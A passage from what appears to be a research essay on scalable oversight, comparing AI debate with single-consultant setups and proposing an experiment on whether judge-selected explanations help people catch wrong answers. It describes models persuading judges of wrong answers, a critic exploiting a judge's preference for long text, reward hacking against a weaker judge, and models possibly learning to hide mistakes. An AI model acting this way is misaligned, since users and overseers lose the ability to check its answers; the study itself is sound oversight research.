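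A later batch used weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 selection and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16. People judged these debates less accurately than they judged GPT-4 Turbo's debates, and the weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants. Both results match the trends for model judges. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo both used best-of-16, so the difference between their results must come from the models or the questions.

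This batch also hints that people and models find different things persuasive. On the model judges' ratings, the Claude debater was 139 points ahead of the GPT-3.5 debater, enough to win about 69% of their debates. With human judges, the two produced very similar results.

### Other experiments with people

A year earlier, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of story questions. Its debaters and consultants were either people, many from New York University's debate team, or GPT-4. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 instead, with GPT-4o arguing from reference sources. None of these studies, nor the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, used a model judge to select arguments.

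The last column gives the catch rate when a consultant defended a wrong answer. For two of the studies, this rate is calculated from other published figures.

| Study | Who argued | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Catch rate in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | 60% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 87% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | 88% | 78% | 56–67% |
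| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% | not published |

Debate failed to beat consultancy only with GPT-4 in 2023. This may be because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that people didn't need an opponent to expose them. People caught 87% of the wrong answers it gave as a consultant, whereas human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. They accepted only 74% of GPT-4's right answers, perhaps because a consultant they never caught lying could still be lying. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent in debates, where over a third of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters.

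In their first small batch, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as the 2023 study, without a model judge selecting the arguments. People still did better with debate, so selection is not what made AI debate work in 2024. The prompts, questions and judges differed from those in the 2023 study, and any of these could explain why it worked.

The COVID-19 study had 68 participants, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. They judged each claim before and after hearing from the models, so a consultant's effect can be split into d' and c. The counts below are calculated from published percentages. "Accepted" means that the participant's verdict matched the position the consultant argued for.

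| Consultancy | Right positions accepted | Catch rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the consultant | 61.9% | 60.9% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| After | 83.9% | 37.4% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

As with JUPE's judges, nearly all of the change was in c, the general leaning toward answering "true" or "false". Among participants with mainstream views, the catch rate fell from 64% to 29%. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. If participants had no general leaning either way, d', which measures how well they told true claims from false ones, rose from about 0.67 to 1.05.

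Consultancy looks worse here than it might in ordinary use. At the rates in the table, it would produce more correct verdicts than debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time, though people would still miss most of the consultant's errors.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text to quote from. The questions covered ten technologies unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who had a consultancy. The debate group had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. Yet confidence rose more in the consultancy group, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

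Debates from the same set affected model judges quite differently. Without instructions to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who tested debate on one of these judges could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about how it affects people. However, the larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less to gain.

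### How an opponent changes the incentive

A consultant arguing for a wrong answer benefits from making it convincing, and the reader has to find the flaw alone. In a debate, both models still aim only to persuade, but the one arguing against the wrong answer does that best by exposing the flaw to the reader. Unlike OpenAI's prover-verifier game, debate can penalize convincing mistakes without known answers.

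Under the Elo formula, the chance that a judge picks the right answer in a debate depends on the rating of the side defending it minus the rating of the side defending the wrong one. If selection adds 100 points to both, the chance stays the same. The catch rate falls only if the wrong side gains more than the right side. In a consultancy, there is no opposing side to offset the gain, so any increase in the persuasiveness of wrong answers lowers the catch rate. Selection doesn't have to help the right side more, but it did for model judges reading these stories.

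The human data suggest that an opponent helps mainly by keeping people who start out right from changing to a wrong answer. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, 18 of the 41 people who started out right (44%) switched to the wrong answer after a consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 (11%) after a debate. Among those who started out wrong, 16 of 39 (41%) corrected themselves after a consultancy and 19 of 54 (35%) after a debate. The pattern was similar for COVID-19 participants with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates, and from wrong to right in 15.5% of sessions under both methods. Participants with skeptical views showed no clear difference between the methods.

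Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could also give some weight to a claim simply because an opponent with every reason to refute it had not managed to. The human debates in 2023 averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the consultancies, and debaters supplied fewer quotes per round than consultants.

### What debate needs in order to work

The opponent must have evidence that the reader can trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes from debates, model judges became less accurate, but with quotes alone they did better than with both quotes and arguments, much as Google DeepMind's fact-checkers did. Without verified quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Debates about technology without such quotes did make people more accurate, but they still ended up right less than 60% of the time.

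For debate to help, one of the answers also has to be right, and its defender has to be able to show this. The experiments always included a right answer, but a user may face two wrong ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped a model judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two sides probably need to respond to each other too. The DeepMind fact-checkers did not clearly benefit from two opposed outputs that were written separately.

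Debate only helps if readers pay attention, and even motivated readers sometimes didn't. In the 2023 study, judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the human debates they got wrong, and stopped after a single round in 25% of those debates. Khan and colleagues kept only 21 of the 30 people they recruited, choosing them for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, so ordinary users may do worse.

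Finally, the judge must not have a weakness that is easier to exploit than the opponent's errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported gains from training debaters to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether debate could keep a model from exploiting a fixed, weaker judge. The model wrote solutions to math problems, and a copy of it, the critic, earned reward by convincing the judge that the solutions were wrong. Without the critic, the judge's approval rose while the solutions got worse. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%.

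In early runs, however, the judge favored long text, so the critic's comments grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, but they say the limits also kept the critic from explaining some errors properly. They did not test whether the longer critiques would also have misled people.

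## An experiment that would separate the two effects

Most studies of what judges reward, like Kenton and colleagues' work on debate, did not test whether people could find the errors in text that scored well. The table lists the main experiments from each line of research.

| Study | What researchers varied or optimized | Who evaluated the result | Right and wrong answers | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
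| Cai and colleagues | Explanations of fixed answers | Judges | Both | Counted for judges |
| Palod and colleagues | Explanations of fixed answers | People | Both | Counted for people |
| Ajwani and colleagues | Explanations meant to persuade | People and models | Wrong only | Not counted |
| Hou and colleagues | Citations in existing answers | People and judges | No answer key | Not counted |
| Kim and colleagues (sources) | Sources and explanations | People | Both | Counted for people |
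| Villavicencio and colleagues | Displays of uncertainty | People | Both | Counted for people |
| Jain and colleagues | Parts of a judge's output | People | Both | Counted for people |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Training against a small verifier | People and verifiers | Both | Overall accuracy only, for people |
| Wen and colleagues | Training on predicted human approval | People | Both | Counted for people |
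| Liu and colleagues | Training against LLM judges | Judges | No answer key | Not counted |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate arguments selected by a judge | People and judges | Both | Counted for people, but only with selected arguments |

None of these studies compared how many errors people caught when given a judge's preferred explanation and when given a different explanation of the same answer.

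Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but with models as the readers. They sampled five responses to each question, picked one in various ways (for example, by asking the model which was best), and measured how well a small model could judge it. No selection method consistently helped the small model. They also followed two models through training. The models' accuracy rose by up to 56 percentage points, while the readers' balanced accuracy barely changed. In one case, justifications helped the readers catch 72% of the wrong answers they had missed without them, but only 60% after the model had trained on preferences. However, the five responses could contain different answers, so picking one could change the answer as well as the explanation. The 19 students in the human part of the study did not compare selected responses or stages of training.

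### Fixed answers with different explanations

The experiment would start with 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. A model would write eight explanations of each, following eight different instructions, such as to number the steps or to argue both for and against the answer. Each reader would see an answer in one of five conditions:

- no explanation
- one of the eight explanations, picked at random
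- the explanation that a judge scores highest
- the explanation that pilot readers rate highest
- the explanation written under the instruction that gave a separate group of pilot readers the highest d'

The most important comparison is between the explanation the judge picked and the one picked at random. Both come from the same eight explanations, so any difference is due to the judge's selection and not to having an explanation at all.

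The last condition tests whether any of the eight instructions produces explanations that help people more than the judge's picks do. Choosing an instruction is less prone to chance than choosing individual explanations. If ten pilot readers judged each explanation of a wrong answer, and all eight explanations were equally good, the best would still look about 22 points better than average by chance. Pooling each instruction's results across all 50 wrong answers shrinks that to about 3 points. A developer could also use the chosen instruction on new questions without knowing the answers.

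Zhu and colleagues' results suggest two instructions to include. For math, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to mention disagreements. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewrite flagged the doubtful ones. Both methods helped the models that read the justifications. Making the text simpler or more structured did not help them consistently, and they did worse on school arithmetic.

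Researchers should keep explanations that contradict their own answers, because filtering them out as ordinary quality control would discard some of the explanations that best expose an error. They should also make the explanations similar in length, since judges often favor longer text and length may affect how well people check it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested the effect of length on checking by having 24 people judge outputs of 42 to 150 words, including seven with planted errors.

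The judge's question also needs to stay fixed, because Arunkumar found that the same judge could be nearly useless or nearly perfect at spotting useful explanations, depending on the question. The main condition could ask for overall quality, a common use of judges. A separate call could ask whether a reader would notice if the answer were wrong, to see whether that leads to better picks. The judge may not need to come from a different company than the writer, since leaving out the explanations each judge had written hardly changed Arunkumar's results.

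In the main test, people and several automated judges would accept or reject the same answers under the same conditions. The researchers would calculate the catch rate, d' and c for each group and record how long people took. The judge that picked the explanations should give new verdicts, because the high scores that got them picked will partly reflect luck. In the pilot, one group should rate explanations and another should judge answers, so that nobody's rating depends on a verdict they have just given.

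### Answers with known errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of correct and flawed solutions that experts have checked. One of them, Python650, suits this experiment. It contains 648 programs for competition problems, about half with a subtle bug that GPT-4 inserted and then failed to notice. The program is the answer, so researchers can change the explanation without changing the answer. They can also ask a reader who rejects a program for an input that makes it fail, then run the program to check. This would separate readers who found the bug from those who only suspected one.

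The expert baseline on these programs is 98% correct, so an explanation could hardly improve it. The experiment would therefore need less experienced programmers or a short time limit. Leading models had also matched or beaten the expert baselines on most of the five datasets by 2025, so researchers would have to check that their judges still made mistakes on the chosen items.

The medical dataset's wrong answers are GPT-4's own mistakes, which makes them more realistic than planted bugs, but they are very hard to check. The clinician who served as the baseline accepted 92% of right answers and caught only 44% of wrong ones. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, so 10,000 judgments would take more than 4,800 hours.

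Another set, GPQA Diamond Plus, has correct and deliberately misleading solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions, with the first error marked. Because the error is part of the explanation, a new explanation of the same wrong answer may have an error in a different place, and experts would have to mark the errors again.

### How many judgments it would take

In Palod and colleagues' exam study, people who saw only the answer caught about 47% of wrong answers. Suppose the judge's pick lowers a catch rate of 47% to 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, each condition needs about

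n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments of wrong answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.249 + 0.233) / 0.01, or about 380. With the 100 judgments per condition in the exam study, only a change of about 20 points would be detectable.

This calculation treats every judgment as independent, but some people are more skeptical than others. If each person saw only one condition and judged m wrong answers, the number needed would grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. There is no good estimate of r for this task. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often users question a chatbot's answers and found a correlation of about 0.2 within conversations. With that value and ten wrong answers per person, the number needed would rise from 380 to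 about 1,090.

Showing every person all five conditions, with different answers in each, would be cheaper. A skeptical reader would then affect all the conditions about equally. Zhu and colleagues did something similar, alternating answers with and without a justification and never showing a student the same problem twice.

Detecting a change in d' takes more judgments than detecting a change in catch rate. The exam questions would be a poor choice because people's d' was only about 0.2 without an explanation and could hardly fall. Suppose instead that readers start with a d' of 1, accepting 69% of right answers and catching 69% of wrong ones. If their catch rate falls to 59% and they accept right answers as often as before, d' falls by about 0.27. Detecting that fall takes about 740 judgments of wrong answers and 740 of right ones per condition. Testing three comparisons with a stricter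 significance threshold raises each figure to nearly 1,000.

Five conditions would then need 10,000 judgments. At three minutes per answer, 500 people could each judge 20 answers in an hour. At the $70 an hour paid in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, this would cost $35,000, plus the pilot. Kirchner and colleagues collected more judgments than this from 75 contractors, so the size is realistic.

### What each result would mean

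The table compares the judge's pick with the random explanation. The first three rows are the possibilities described at the start.

| Change for judges | Change for people | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| d' rises | d' rises | The judge prefers text that makes errors easier to see |
| c falls, d' stays the same | c falls, d' stays the same | The judge prefers text that persuades judges and people alike |
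| c falls, d' stays the same or falls | None | The judge prefers text that exploits a weakness people don't share |
| d' rises | None | The text helps judges, but people can't use it, perhaps for lack of time |
| None | c falls | The judge prefers persuasive text even though it doesn't sway its own verdicts |

People's d' could also fall, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, and that would be worse than persuasion alone. A result should count as no change in d' only if the interval excludes any change large enough to matter. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers per condition, the 95% interval for a difference in d' would extend about 0.16 either way, so the experiment could rule out a large change but not a small one.

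The other two conditions help explain these results. If the judge's pick and the explanation people rate highest lower the catch rate equally, replacing the judge with human ratings would not solve the problem. If the instruction chosen for error detection does no better than showing no explanation, the problem may lie in the writing model, since even a perfect judge could not pick a useful explanation from eight useless ones.

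An explanation is still useful if it lets people catch the same errors in half the time, but it may not be worth using if it raises the catch rate only by making them read for twice as long.

### Training a model against the judge

Training can optimize explanations much more strongly than choosing from eight. In a second stage, researchers would train a model with the judge's score as its reward and save copies at several points during training. Liu and colleagues tested such copies with the training judge and a stronger judge. This experiment would also have people judge them.

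Wen and colleagues tested people only before and after training, so they could have missed an early improvement followed by a decline. Liu and colleagues saw that pattern in the stronger judge's scores when the training judge did not reason. Five copies of the model, including the starting one, would probably be enough to show such a pattern.

Training changes the model's answers as well as its explanations. To separate these changes, each copy should answer new questions and also write explanations for the 100 fixed answers from the first stage. The fixed answers would show whether the explanations had become more persuasive or more informative. The new answers would show how many errors readers miss in practice, which also depends on how many the model makes.

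A second model, trained on known answers, would show which changes come from the judge's reward and which come from reinforcement learning in general. The experiment needs several runs because a model may find a judge's weakness in one run but not in the next. Readers should see output from all the copies in random order, as in Kirchner and colleagues' main test.

If people's d' on the fixed answers rises along with the judge's scores, training against this judge teaches the model to write explanations that people can check. If their c falls but their d' does not rise, it teaches the model to persuade people. Both could happen in the same run if the model first learns to write clearly and later, when clearer writing no longer raises its score, learns to hide its mistakes.

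### Choices that could reverse the result

The experiment should include readers with different levels of skill and report their results separately. Zhu and colleagues' students had all passed a math test and didn't much need a justification, while Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't check much of what they read. An explanation is most likely to make a difference for readers whose skill falls between these extremes.

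The choice of task could also change the result. On LSAT questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw a language model's explanations accepted 89% of its correct predictions and were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. Testing only LSAT questions might suggest that explanations protect people from model errors, while testing only medical questions might suggest the opposite.

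**Time and sources.** The time limits in the studies above run from 45 seconds to ten minutes, and shorter limits probably make people depend more on the explanation. Zhu and colleagues also banned calculators, scratch paper and web searches, which makes the explanation more important than it would be in ordinary work. At least some readers should have more time and access to sources, especially if the explanations contain citations.

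Making half the answers wrong is efficient, but a person who expects many errors may check more carefully. Recchia and colleagues' medical work offers a little evidence on this. Partway through, they told clinicians that the model was right only 20% of the time on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, while the others' combined agreement stayed at 54%. The questions had also changed, so even that drop may not be due to the warning.

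A more realistic test would make 10% of the answers wrong. Keeping the same number of wrong answers would take 50,000 judgments instead of 10,000. A smaller version could compare only the judge's pick and the random explanation, which would take 20,000.

Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone who was 60% sure would expect to earn $5.80 by claiming full confidence, $3.20 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

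Paying the same amount for every correct verdict would be simpler, but in medicine or law, accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a right one. Payments that reflect this should make people stricter, which would raise the catch rate in every condition. If people stopped trusting explanations altogether, the difference between conditions could disappear.

### Simulated readers and real conversations

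Using models in place of human readers would cost far less, but it would assume what the experiment is meant to test. If a simulated reader and a judge share a weakness, the simulation will make it look as if people share it too. Zhu and colleagues also found that agreement between models and students depended heavily on the set-up. It was close to chance (a kappa of 0.07) when the models judged answers immediately and without justifications, but rose to 0.48 when they could reason first.

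Simulated users have done poorly even at the simpler job of playing customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people and models act as customers of the same AI shopping assistant. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the assistant's success rate from 67% to 76%. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers chose these tasks after only five simulated attempts at each. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

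The differences between groups of people are harder to attribute to chance, because the groups did tasks from the same pool. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The customer was at fault in 62% of failed conversations when a person played the customer, and in 40% when a model did. Simulated readers could still help find confusing instructions or broken items before the experiment begins, but their catch rates should not replace people's.

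One limitation of an experiment with real people is that it makes everyone give a verdict. Biswas and Lin studied what users do when nobody asks them to check. They used a model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbot answers. When users were responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed it. In the other replies, users carried on without visibly questioning the answer, though some may have checked it elsewhere. The records also don't show whether the users who objected were right.

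How often users questioned answers varied widely. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned the answer more than 70% of the time. The experiment should therefore report how catch rates vary between people, because an average could hide a small group of careful readers and a larger group who catch almost nothing.

Users also had little to check. About 32% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% of all answers included a web address. The 32% figure is uncertain because the software that detected these appeals made many mistakes. If judges reward such appeals, an explanation could score well without giving readers anything to check.

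To test how far the results hold when people aren't told to look for errors, some participants could just use the answers to complete a task, such as fixing a program or choosing a product. They could question the model, open a source or continue. The catch rate would be the share of wrong answers they did not act on, and it would probably be lower than when participants are told to check.
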